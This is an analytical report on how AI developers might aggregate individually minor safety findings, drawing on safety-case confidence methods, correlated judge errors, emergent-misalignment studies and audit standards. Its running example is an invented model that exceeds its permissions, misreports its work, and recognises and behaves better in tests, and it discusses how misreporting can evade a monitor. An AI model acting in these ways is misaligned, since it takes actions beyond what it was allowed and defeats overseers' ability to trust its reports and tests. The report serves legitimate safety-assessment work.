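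The product formula multiplies the confidences together, which is right if the claims are independent and the main claim needs all of them. The other formula adds the doubts, where 90% confidence in a claim means 10% doubt. Confidence in the main claim is then at least 100% minus the total doubt, or zero if the total exceeds 100%, whether or not the claims are independent.

These are the earlier calculations expressed as confidence instead of risk. If the developer is 99.5% confident that each of A to D will cause no serious incident, adding the four 0.5% doubts leaves 98.0% confidence that none will, and multiplying the four confidence levels gives 98.01%. These figures match the total risks of 2.0% and 1.99%.

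The formulas can give very different results when confidence is lower. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from an AI safety case by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, who wanted to show that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company would have to detect new attacks (48% confidence), revise its safety case in time (81%) and then take the system offline (56%).

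- The product is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.
- The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives 0.

The zero is the lowest confidence compatible with the three figures if nobody knows how they are related. It doesn't mean that the plan is certain to fail. In this case the product of the three figures is exact, because each figure after the first already assumes that the previous step succeeded.

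Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use. For a long argument with many layers, both formulas give very low confidence in the main claim, almost regardless of how good the argument is. Neither formula accounts for why the argument contains several claims. Sometimes each claim covers a different danger, and all of them must be true. In other cases, several claims support the same conclusion in different ways, and each additional one should increase confidence.

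For instance, a team might be 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate automated analysis. The product formula would give 85.5%, which is lower than the confidence from either method alone. If the methods fail independently, the team should instead multiply the doubts (5% × 10% = 0.5%), which raises confidence to 99.5%.

The new method uses a formula suited to the structure of each step. The choice of formula makes a large difference, as this example with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% shows.

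| Formula | When it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All three claims must be true, and their dependence is unknown | At least 55% |
| Product | All three must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Average | Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 85% |
| Highest value | All three address the same doubts, with complete overlap | 90% |
| Product of doubts | Each addresses the same doubts independently | 99.7% |

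The older formulas still suit Findings A to D, because the model is safe only if none of the four causes an incident. Multiplying the doubts would be a serious mistake, because it would treat each finding as an extra safeguard against the others and put the total risk below one in a billion.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, researchers at NASA, examined 12 published methods for calculating this kind of confidence and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, found that all 12 could produce implausible results. In several methods, 19 strong claims could outweigh one very weak claim and leave the main claim looking sound. In one method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%.

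They also showed that an average can depend on how the evidence is divided. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without adding any evidence. A developer that averaged its evaluation results could improve its score in the same way, by splitting its good results into more items.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check an argument's logic before calculating anything, and that reviewers would reject a case with a very weak claim at that stage. They also consider the splitting example contrived, since confidence in each smaller piece of evidence ought to be lower. The first reply is reasonable, but it leaves the most important decision to a judgement made before the calculation. If reviewers accept a claim that they should have rejected, the calculation may hide the error.

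Their report also contains a simple formula for the possibility that the argument itself is wrong:

overall risk = P(right) × risk if right + P(wrong) × risk if wrong

The developer of the invented model could use this if it believed that Findings A to D overlap completely. The total risk is 0.5% if the developer is right and up to 2.0% if it is wrong. With 90% confidence in the overlap, the overall risk is at most 0.65%. To be sure of staying within the 1% tolerance, the developer needs to be at least two-thirds confident. Reviewers can debate whether it has that much confidence much more easily than they can debate the exact degree of dependence.

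### Starting from the total

A developer can decide at the start how much total risk it will accept and divide that among the ways things could go wrong, instead of adding up findings at the end. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours comes from a total of this kind. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains the underlying rule that such a failure should not be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. That is up to 1.5 billion hours, so the failure rate has to be about one in a billion per hour or lower.

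The limit therefore rests on a judgement about how many hours all aircraft of one type will fly. At exactly one failure per billion hours, a particular catastrophic failure would be expected to happen between 0.15 and 1.5 times over the life of the type. If the aircraft had 100 different ways to fail catastrophically (an invented number) and each just met the limit, the expected total would be 15 to 150. A limit on each failure limits the total only if somebody has worked out how many possible failures there are.

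With a total limit of 1%, the developer of the invented model might allot 0.2% to each of Findings A to D and 0.2% to undiscovered problems. Each finding is at 0.5%, so all four would exceed their limits. The developer could add safeguards, restrict use to reduce exposure, or argue openly for a higher total. The shares needn't be equal, and the developer might allot more to a risk that is hard to reduce.

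Such a budget is valid however much the findings overlap, because the sum of their individual risks is always an upper limit on the combined risk. It may be stricter than necessary if they overlap heavily. It also requires the same definition of "serious incident" for every finding, and harms that can't be measured in the same unit need a different approach.

The main weakness of dividing a company's risk budget by the number of findings is that more thorough testing tends to produce more findings, which makes every share smaller. The company should instead assign shares to outcomes, such as damage to a customer's systems, before testing begins, and count each finding against the outcome it could cause. METR's suggested yearly tolerance for damage to critical infrastructure could be used this way. The company would also need one budget for all its models, since ten models that each carry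 a 1% risk could together carry a risk of nearly 10%.

Testing alone can't confirm such small rates, which is a problem aviation regulators have had to address. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take around 115,000 years of testing to support the one-in-a-billion figure. Regulators instead rely on prior confidence in the design. If engineers are already 95% sure that a system has no critical faults, a period without failures supports a forecast of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. Regulators also need assurance at first only for a few aircraft over a few months, and the record of those aircraft then supports wider use.

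AI developers could copy the gradual release, but they have less time to learn from it. At 2 million tasks a day, the hypothetical model would reach a billion tasks in 500 days. Developers also can't claim the same confidence before release. The 2024 paper describes aircraft assurance as requiring near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody has that for a large language model.

### Risks that arise from a combination

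A budget can still miss an incident that requires two failures at once. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace look for such incidents using probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. For a power network, engineers can list the components, work out how they are connected, and combine their known failure rates.

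Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer directly to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and an AI agent may fail in ways that no engineer has mapped. In their version, assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, then trace possible paths to harm in the wider world. They record their assumptions, and an accompanying workbook combines their estimates in a risk report card.

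Wisakanto and colleagues' most useful addition for minor findings is their attention to interactions. They warn that risks often come from two or more capabilities working together unexpectedly, and that "seemingly minor risks can combine and amplify" in ways that separate analysis misses. They criticise companies' safety frameworks for overlooking these interactions. An assessor who followed their approach would ask what one capability makes possible when another is also present, before asking how large a risk either poses.

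Because there is so little data on AI accidents, the method uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. The total can therefore be too imprecise to show whether the risk is within the developer's tolerance. If all four findings fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%, their sum could be anywhere from 0.4% to 4%, and a tolerance of 1% lies inside that range. The developer would have to narrow the estimates or use the upper end as the total.

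Tracing the path is still useful because it shows which rates to measure. In the invented model, an overstep does the most damage if the model misreports it and the company's monitor also misses it. If the monitor misses 5% of all oversteps, multiplying that by the separate rates for A and D gives 0.003 hidden oversteps a day, or about one a year. But if tests showed that the model misreports 30% of its oversteps, and that the monitor misses 40% of those because it relies partly on the model's own account, there would be 12 a day.

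## Do several weak signs point to one hidden fault?

If an AI agent sometimes exceeds its permissions and sometimes gives a false account of its work, it may have two small faults, or one larger fault with two symptoms. Even if neither symptom has hurt anyone, the larger fault might cause something worse once millions of people use the model.

One hypothesis is that training taught the invented model to look successful rather than to succeed. Such a model might exceed its permissions to finish a task (Finding A), claim to have finished when it hadn't (D), and look for signs that somebody is grading it (E). But sound models also do these things occasionally, so the developer has to work out how much the three findings should raise its suspicion.

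### From 1% to 21%

The prior is the probability that the developer gives the hypothesis before considering the findings. Suppose it is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each of A, D and E is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true. If the findings are independent, the developer multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio:

1/99 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/99

Odds of 27 to 99 are a probability of 27/126, or about 21%. If all three findings repeat the same information, D and E add nothing to A, and the probability is only 3/102, or about 3%.

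Most real cases probably lie in between. The developer can ask how much more likely the hypothesis makes D once A has appeared, and how much more likely it makes E once A and D have both appeared. If those ratios are 1.5 and 1.2, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4, and the probability is about 5%.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior | If the findings repeat each other | If they are independent |
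|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 21% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% |

Two reviewers who agree about every finding can therefore still disagree about the model. They should at least write down their priors and what those priors are based on.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe several measures of the weight of evidence, meaning how much a piece of evidence contributes to a conclusion. One comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, and another from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

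Good's measure = log [ P(finding, if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding, if it is false) ]

Keynes's measure = log [ P(hypothesis, given the finding) / P(hypothesis) ]

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the weights of independent findings add up. In base 10, A, D and E each weigh 0.48, and together they weigh 1.43. Keynes's measure compares the probability after the finding with the prior, so that the evidence isn't credited for a belief that was already strong. It gives 0.47 for one finding and 1.33 for all three.

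The two measures can give quite different impressions. If a reviewer's confidence rises from 50% to 90%, Keynes's measure is 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". Good's measure is 0.95, because the odds have risen ninefold. Good's is probably more useful for minor findings, since reviewers must estimate how often a sound model would produce the same result to calculate it. They can easily forget to consider this when a finding fits a worrying explanation.

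Bloomfield and Rushby also work out which further evidence is worth collecting. A new finding supports a hypothesis most when it would be surprising given the earlier findings alone, but unsurprising if the hypothesis were also true. A developer that has seen oversteps in one set of tasks would learn little from more oversteps in similar tasks, and more from giving the model an impossible task and checking whether it admits failure.

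*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies these measures to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. It concludes that experts would have to estimate the values, and notes that the method sets no threshold for sufficient weight. To estimate other probabilities in the case, the paper tries a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of one OpenAI model playing 40 professional roles between them. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but instances of the same model may well make the same mistakes.

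### When ten opinions are worth three and a half

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges make mistakes together. Developers use such judges to grade other models' answers and often treat agreement between them as confirmation. The main group had ten judges, built by giving each of five open models two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs of answers with trusted labels, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21.

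The effective number of independent judges is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. If the errors of fifty simulated experts had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the panel would be worth about two independent experts.

Better judges still tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

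Counting several judges' votes on the same pair of answers as separate evidence can change a conclusion. In one category of tasks, a statistical test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two sets of answers in 79% of samples. A test that counted each pair once found a significant difference in 52%.

Choosing a grader from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading judges from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) even found correlated errors between language models and a different type of automated judge. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, which suggests that switching companies should help.

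Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence when they added weaker open models to the leading ones. The mixed group of eleven provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three best judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

Tests can have more in common than their graders, so the developer of the invented model should look for other shared features before multiplying the ratios for A, D and E.

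| What the tests may share | How it could produce several findings in a sound model | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Unclear instructions about permissions lead to oversteps, and to reports that look false | Rewrite the instructions and repeat the tests |
| Grader | One automated judge misreads both the permitted scope and the model's report | Compare a sample of its verdicts with system logs or human grades |
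| Test environment | An artificial-looking server prompts remarks about testing, and a broken tool reports success when an action has failed | Repeat the tests in a copy of a real working environment |
| Test runs | A, D and E all come from the same few transcripts | Count the separate runs behind each finding |

*Mind the GAP* (2026) studied whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out with tools. It ran each configuration three times with the same model and scenario text, so the runs were not independent. When only one run of each configuration was kept, 13 of the 16 significant results remained significant. The three that did not were the smallest effects, which are also the most like minor findings.

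### Five alarms from a sound model

A developer that runs enough tests will find weak signs of a fault in any model. If each of 100 independent tests raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models, a sound model will set off five alarms on average. The chance of three or more is 88%, so a reviewer who looks afterwards for three alarms that fit one explanation will usually have at least three to choose from.

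Statisticians deal with this by making each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction, which *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) describes as the most common approach, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.05%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that it controls the expected share of false alarms among the alarms that remain.

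Either correction works only if the developer counts every test it ran. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, applies the correction to all comparisons, not just those someone might want to report. Likewise, readers of a system card can't properly judge three alarms without knowing how many tests could have produced them.

Corrections for multiple comparisons also make real faults harder to find. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Bonferroni correction detected the real effect only 21% of the time and Benjamini–Hochberg 26%. Both kept the rate of false alarms below 3%.

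Many safety tests have low statistical power even before any correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that eight sets of tests had between a 15% and a 59% chance of distinguishing a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to raise that chance to 80%.

Another problem is that a correction for multiple tests only detects alarms that are convincing by themselves. Suppose 12 of the 100 tests raise an alarm at the 5% level, but none meets the stricter 0.05% threshold. The Bonferroni correction would dismiss all 12. Yet a sound model would set off 12 or more alarms only about 0.4% of the time, so the total is suspicious.

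This again depends on the tests being independent. If the 100 tests are ten groups of ten near-identical tests, and the tests in a group always go off together, then two groups going off is enough to produce more than 12 alarms. With a sound model, that would happen about 9% of the time.

Likelihood ratios can take account of the whole set of results, including the tests that the model passed. Suppose each test raises an alarm for 5% of sound models and 15% of models with the hidden fault. An alarm then has a ratio of 3, as in the worked example. A pass has a ratio of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89, so one pass is very weak evidence that the model is sound. But 97 passes are strong evidence. With a prior of 1% and independent tests, the results are:

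| Alarms in 100 tests | Probability of the hidden fault |
|---|---|
| 3 | Less than 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.006% |
| 9 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 23% |
| 15 | 92% |

Three alarms out of 100 would therefore make the fault much less likely than it seemed at the start. The earlier figure of 21% holds only if the other 97 tests are irrelevant to the hypothesis, for instance because the fault affects how an agent pursues and reports its tasks but not how it answers questions about chemistry. The developer has to decide which tests the fault would affect, preferably before seeing the results.

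### Which misbehaviours go together?

Researchers can study this question by deliberately giving a model a fault. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broad misbehaviour.

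In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how broad the effect is. They trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow sets of bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice, and then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on other subjects. They also trained the same models on good examples, in nearly every case with the same prompts. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate, training on bad examples raised misbehaviour by 0.23 on average, while training on good examples lowered it by 0.02.

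The eight misbehaviours mostly rose together. One common factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and the eight measures gave only about as much information as 1.6 independent measures would. This supports the idea that failures that seem unrelated can share a cause.

Deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were the main exceptions, since both varied partly independently of the other behaviours. If that pattern holds for the invented model, partial help with chemistry (B) is weak evidence of whether the model also has a habit of looking successful. However, the automated judges agreed with human grades least often on these two behaviours, so poor grading may be part of why they seemed separate.

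The study's figures can also provide rough likelihood ratios. This table compares how often Llama 3.3 70B, one of the eight models, misbehaved before and after bad training, averaged over the training sets.

| Behaviour | Before | After | Likelihood ratio of one such answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 46% | 70% | 1.5 |
| Help with weapons | 6.5% | 14% | 2.2 |
| Discrimination | 12% | 42% | 3.4 |
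| Abusive content | 0.5% | 31% | About 60 |

Deception was the most common of the four after bad training, but one deceptive answer is weak evidence of the fault because the original model also gave many on the same questions. An abusive answer is much stronger evidence because the original model hardly ever gave one. Rather than guessing 3 for each ratio, a developer would do better to estimate the ratios for A, D and E in the same way, by deliberately training some copies of a model to look successful and comparing them with sound copies.

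Real faults may be subtler than those that come from training on a few thousand bad examples, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. The researchers suggest this may be because their training method reached only part of the model's unusual architecture, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists such faults.

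*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the invented model's supposed fault. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests by altering them, skipping them or writing in the expected results, then checked whether the model also deceived in other ways. In a related experiment on o3-mini, sabotage of human oversight increased after training that rewarded cheating and decreased in the comparison model. Rewarding the appearance of success can therefore lead to misbehaviour beyond the original task, although the paper claims this only for "some" misaligned behaviours.

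Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, looked for common causes in 24 existing models without creating a fault. They tested the models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. Models that did well on one behaviour generally did well on others. A single factor explained 60% of the variation, and the next largest explained only 8%. Only self-preservation did not fit the pattern.

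It is less clear what this single factor is. It correlated at 0.72 with the models' general capability, so part of it may be that more capable models handle difficult scenarios better. Developers that train carefully against one failure may also do so against the rest. Because one AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, graded everything, any consistent bias in its grading could make the behaviours look more closely related than they are. Petrova and Burden acknowledge the risk of shared blind spots and the small number of models.

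If a lack of capability makes a sound model both overstep and misreport, A and D will often appear together without any hidden fault, so the developer should use a lower ratio for D once it has seen A.

### What a pass is worth if the model recognised the test

A model that had learned to appear successful would be most likely to behave well when a task looked like a graded test. Finding E therefore also weakens the evidence from tests that the model passed.

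Suppose a sound model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a faulty one passes it 50% of the time. The faulty model is then 0.53 times as likely to pass as the sound one (0.50/0.95). If the faulty model recognises half of such tests as tests, and passes those as often as a sound model would, it passes 72.5% of the time overall and the ratio rises to 0.76. A pass is then weaker evidence that the model is sound, and at a ratio of 1 it would be no evidence at all.

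Two independent passes would lower the probability of the fault from the 21% that A, D and E produced to 7% if the model never recognises the tests, but only to 14% if it recognises half of them. If it recognises them all, the probability would stay at 21%.

Failures also become weaker evidence, because a faulty model that recognises tests fails fewer of them. In this example, the ratio for a failure falls from 10 to 5.5, which is still strong evidence of a fault. Recognition therefore weakens the evidence from passes proportionally more than that from failures.

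Experimental evidence suggests that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, intervened to remove models' awareness of being tested, and misbehaviour reliably increased. But the paper's title states a different concern, that models may also misbehave in tests to please the researchers. If so, some failures are put on for the test, and a developer shouldn't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

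Counting a model's remarks about testing probably doesn't measure its recognition of tests very well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six open models to questions from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and at most 0.2% showed it explicitly. The invented model's 6% would be high by that standard, but a low figure would be less informative.

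The UK's AI Security Institute also asks models directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) treats the answers as a measure of what a model can recognise, separate from what it mentions unprompted. The institute warns that models may inevitably recognise some tests, because many dangerous situations are ones where nobody would use a model yet.

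More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Many system cards rely on automated audits, in which one AI model plays the users and tools that another model encounters. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which 95% of such audits looked less realistic than matching records of real use. When the auditing model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own messages, the share of comparisons in which the audit was judged more realistic rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model mentioned less often that it was being tested. A pass in an improved audit deserves more weight than a pass in an ordinary one, but the improved audits still looked less realistic in most comparisons.

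## Should findings judged insignificant alone be examined again together?

A developer needs a list of the small findings to add up their risks or look for a shared fault, but it won't have one if it closes each finding as soon as it is judged insignificant. Auditors, medical device makers and engineers who write safety cases all return to small problems after accepting them one by one. AI developers should probably do the same, although the objections are serious and some have only partial answers.

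### When ten are acceptable and a hundred are not

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases, developers look for reasons their argument might be wrong, partly to guard against seeing only what they hope to see. They can change the system to remove a doubt, show that the doubt is mistaken, or accept it as a residual doubt. They leave residual doubts out of the rest of the assessment, so they have to justify accepting each one by considering how likely they are to have misjudged it and the worst that could happen if they have. The resulting risk must be below a "threshold for concern".

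Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Can it remain at release? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt is above the threshold by itself | No. The developers must remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold | Yes |
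| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | Yes |

Their example of a minor doubt comes from static analysis, in which a tool checks a program without running it. People review the questions the tool can't settle, and they can make mistakes. Of these reviewed questions, "10 might be OK, but not 100". The tool's warnings about programming style, however, may be negligible no matter how many there are.

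The overall risk grows with the number of decisions, even if each one is equally safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each human decision has an independent 0.1% chance of hiding a serious fault, and the developers will accept a 5% chance overall. Ten decisions carry a risk of about 1%, but a hundred carry a risk of about 9.5%, which is above the developers' limit.

A developer can separate minor findings from negligible ones by imagining a hundred of the same kind. A hundred different ways to get partial help with hazardous chemistry would be alarming, whereas a hundred situations where a model uses American spelling for a British customer would still be only an annoyance.

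All five of the invented model's findings are minor by this test, though finding E is the hardest to classify. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the true yearly risks from A and D are twice the estimates because the model recognised its tests. E then accounts for one percentage point of risk that the estimates missed. A developer that gives this a 20% chance should add 0.2 points to its estimate, which is small but not negligible if the developer will tolerate a total risk of only 1%.

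It is less clear whether the findings are manageable. In the earlier example, findings A to D each carry a 0.5% yearly risk of a serious incident, so unless they overlap heavily, their combined risk is about 2%, above the 1% threshold. But if the developer groups A with D and B with C, each group's risk is about 1%, right at the threshold. The verdict therefore depends on how many findings are grouped together, which the four definitions leave to the assessors.

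Small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to too much doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks that had only seven parts. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, so even a 1% doubt about each would be too large.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that assessors who want more precision can put a number on their confidence that a residual doubt will have no effect, then carry that number through the argument like any other. They also have to record the likelihood of harm, its maximum severity and how many times the problem may occur.

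### Why auditors keep a list of small errors

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are right in every way that matters. An error is "material" if it would probably influence a reasonable reader, so materiality serves as a limit on acceptable error.

The international standard on errors in accounts is ISA 450. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, publishes the British version, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025). Auditors must collect every error they find unless it is "clearly trivial", which is a much lower bar than "not material". A clearly trivial error is of a wholly different order of magnitude or nature from a material one, and is inconsequential even in combination with others. If auditors are unsure whether an error is clearly trivial, they add it to the list.

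Suppose an error in one company's accounts becomes material at £500,000, and the auditor treats anything under £25,000 as clearly trivial. The auditor finds three errors, which overstate profit by £200,000, £150,000 and £100,000. None is material, and neither is the total of £450,000. But the total is close enough to the limit that undiscovered errors could push it over, so the auditor must consider doing more work. The same duty applies if the cause of an error suggests there are others, for instance because an internal check failed or the company used a bad assumption in many places.

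This part of the standard would be especially useful to AI developers because it gives them an option between approving a model and blocking it. They can test more when the findings cluster near their limits or seem to share a cause.

At the end of an audit, the auditor decides whether the uncorrected errors are material "individually or in aggregate". The auditor includes errors of description, even though they can't be added up in pounds. The auditor records the amount below which errors are clearly trivial, every error collected and whether the company corrected it, and the conclusion with its reasons. The company's managers must also state in writing whether they believe the remaining errors are immaterial, singly and together.

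Auditors ask the company to correct every error on the list, including the immaterial ones. This is harder for AI developers because retraining a model to remove one fault may introduce another, whereas an accountant can usually change one figure and work out the effect on the others. When managers have examined an area and corrected the errors they found, the auditor must check whether any remain, and a developer that retrains a model has even more reason to check again.

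*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warns against relying on a numerical limit at all. It sets out the views of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In its main example, several errors together overstate a company's net income by 4%. The managers and the auditor accept this because no single item is wrong by more than 5%.

The SEC staff rejected this reasoning. They accepted 5% as a starting point, but said a smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or conceals something unlawful. They said companies and auditors should consider each error separately first, then all of them together. They also warned that immaterial errors can recur for several years until their combined effect is material. Risk can build up in much the same way over a series of AI models.

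Auditors apply similar reasoning to a company's internal controls, the checks that should prevent or catch errors in its accounts. In the United States, they follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. A control flaw that could let a material error through is a "material weakness", and several lesser flaws can together amount to one.

For example, suppose one employee can both register a new supplier and approve payments to it, and nobody compares the company's records with its bank statements. Either gap might be tolerable without the other, but together they would let the employee pay a fake supplier without anybody noticing.

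The American standard also requires auditors to consider together any flaws that affect the same important account or disclosure, the same type of claim in the accounts (such as that an asset exists), or the same component of internal control. Auditors consider how the flaws interact and how many transactions they expose, including expected future ones. They do not need an exact probability to do this.

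The severity of a flaw does not depend on whether it has already caused an error. An auditor can't dismiss a weak control just because nobody has exploited it, but an AI developer may be tempted to dismiss an overstep because it did no damage. Another control can compensate for the flaw only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. By that standard, a monitor that catches most oversteps would not compensate for Finding A if it missed the ones the model misreports.

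### The separate overall step for medical devices

A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, evaluates the overall residual risk after judging every individual risk acceptable. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly large one. One of its examples is a single protective measure that controls two independent risks. If that measure fails, both risks presumably return at once. An assessor who considered each risk separately would credit the same protection twice.

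The standard's third edition changed how manufacturers make this judgement. Under the second edition, they first compared the overall risk with their criteria and, if it did not meet them, could weigh it against the device's benefits. It was unclear which criteria applied or which individual risks to include. Manufacturers now make one evaluation of all residual risks together, in relation to the benefits of the intended use. They must state the method and criteria in their risk management plan.

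BSI claims that writing down the method in advance "ensures an objective evaluation", which seems too strong, since experts may still disagree about what they see. But a manufacturer that has done so can't easily switch to a more lenient method after seeing the results.

A separate guidance document, ISO/TR 24971, describes possible methods. According to BSI, a manufacturer can collect data and literature on similar devices, and ask a team of experts from different fields to judge the device. Plotting every residual risk by likelihood and severity might also help, because a cluster of points just inside the limit would be easy to see.

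The criteria for the overall risk can differ from those for individual risks. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer can add protections, change the device or restrict its use, such as by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of that works, it must abandon development. An AI developer has similar options. For example, it could release the invented model as a chatbot but not as an agent, which would remove most of the exposure behind A and D.

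A separate step in a standard doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out properly. In *ISO 14971 Clause 7*, a post on a forum for quality professionals, Lazzara writes that some firms conclude that the overall risk is acceptable if each individual risk meets its own criterion. This is only one practitioner's experience, but a loose reading of the EU's Code of Practice would allow AI developers to take the same shortcut.

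### The case against a second look

Five findings can form 26 different combinations of two or more. Fifty can form 1,225 pairs and over a quadrillion combinations in total. No developer can test that many, and delaying a release also has a downside, because people keep using an older model that may be worse. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, exceeded its boundaries much less often than other recent models, so a long review of its small faults would have kept people using models with more of the same faults.

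A developer can reduce the work by examining related findings together. If it sorts fifty findings into ten groups of five, it has 100 pairs to check instead of 1,225, although it may miss a dangerous pair split between two groups. It can also start during testing, as auditors do. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritising doubts by how much each could affect confidence in the conclusion and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

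The SEC's bulletin quotes a former chairman's advice that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds", which is a good reason to keep the review short when little is at stake. If the older model is more dangerous, the reviewers should take that into account, but they need to look at the new model's faults to compare the two.

Critics can also fairly call the groups arbitrary. Reviewers can widen a group until it exceeds the threshold if they want to stop a release, or split it if they want to go ahead. The choice of group already changed the verdict on Findings A to D.

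It would help if developers set written rules before testing to group findings by the harm they could cause and the safeguard they depend on, as American auditors group flaws by the account they affect. Judging the whole model afterwards also limits the effect of splitting a group, since the total stays the same. But developers can't fix every group in advance, because they often suspect a shared cause only after seeing the findings, and by then they may be fitting an explanation to them. According to LexBlog, the SEC's chief accountant has cautioned companies and auditors to put aside their own bias in such judgements, which is good advice but hard to enforce.

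Grouping findings also risks double counting. If finding E has already led the developer to widen its safety margins for A and D, counting E again as part of a group penalises the model twice for the same doubt. Finding A could also be counted twice, in one group because of its harm and in another because of its safeguard.

Accountants solve the second problem by counting each error only once in the overall total. If an error affects several subtotals in a company's accounts, the SEC staff still expect auditors to consider it in each of them. An AI developer can likewise put a finding in several groups to see how it interacts with others, while keeping a single list of estimated harms in which each harm appears once. When it combines findings as evidence, it needs to allow for dependence between them, as in the calculations for adding up risks. If it has already raised its estimates for A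 and D because of E, it shouldn't add a further penalty for the same reason.

Another objection is that a long list of small findings can hide a serious one. A committee that has to read fifty minor findings will have less time for the result that should have stopped the release. The SEC staff expect companies to judge each error by itself before combining any, which partly prevents this problem. Moss Adams (2022), an accounting firm, notes that a later SEC statement repeats the point. But a committee that follows this order can still be tired by the end. The people who prepare the review should therefore give the committee a short summary that puts the most serious groups of findings first, and make the full list available. Barrett and colleagues favour charts over text for this purpose, since the executives who decide may have limited technical knowledge.

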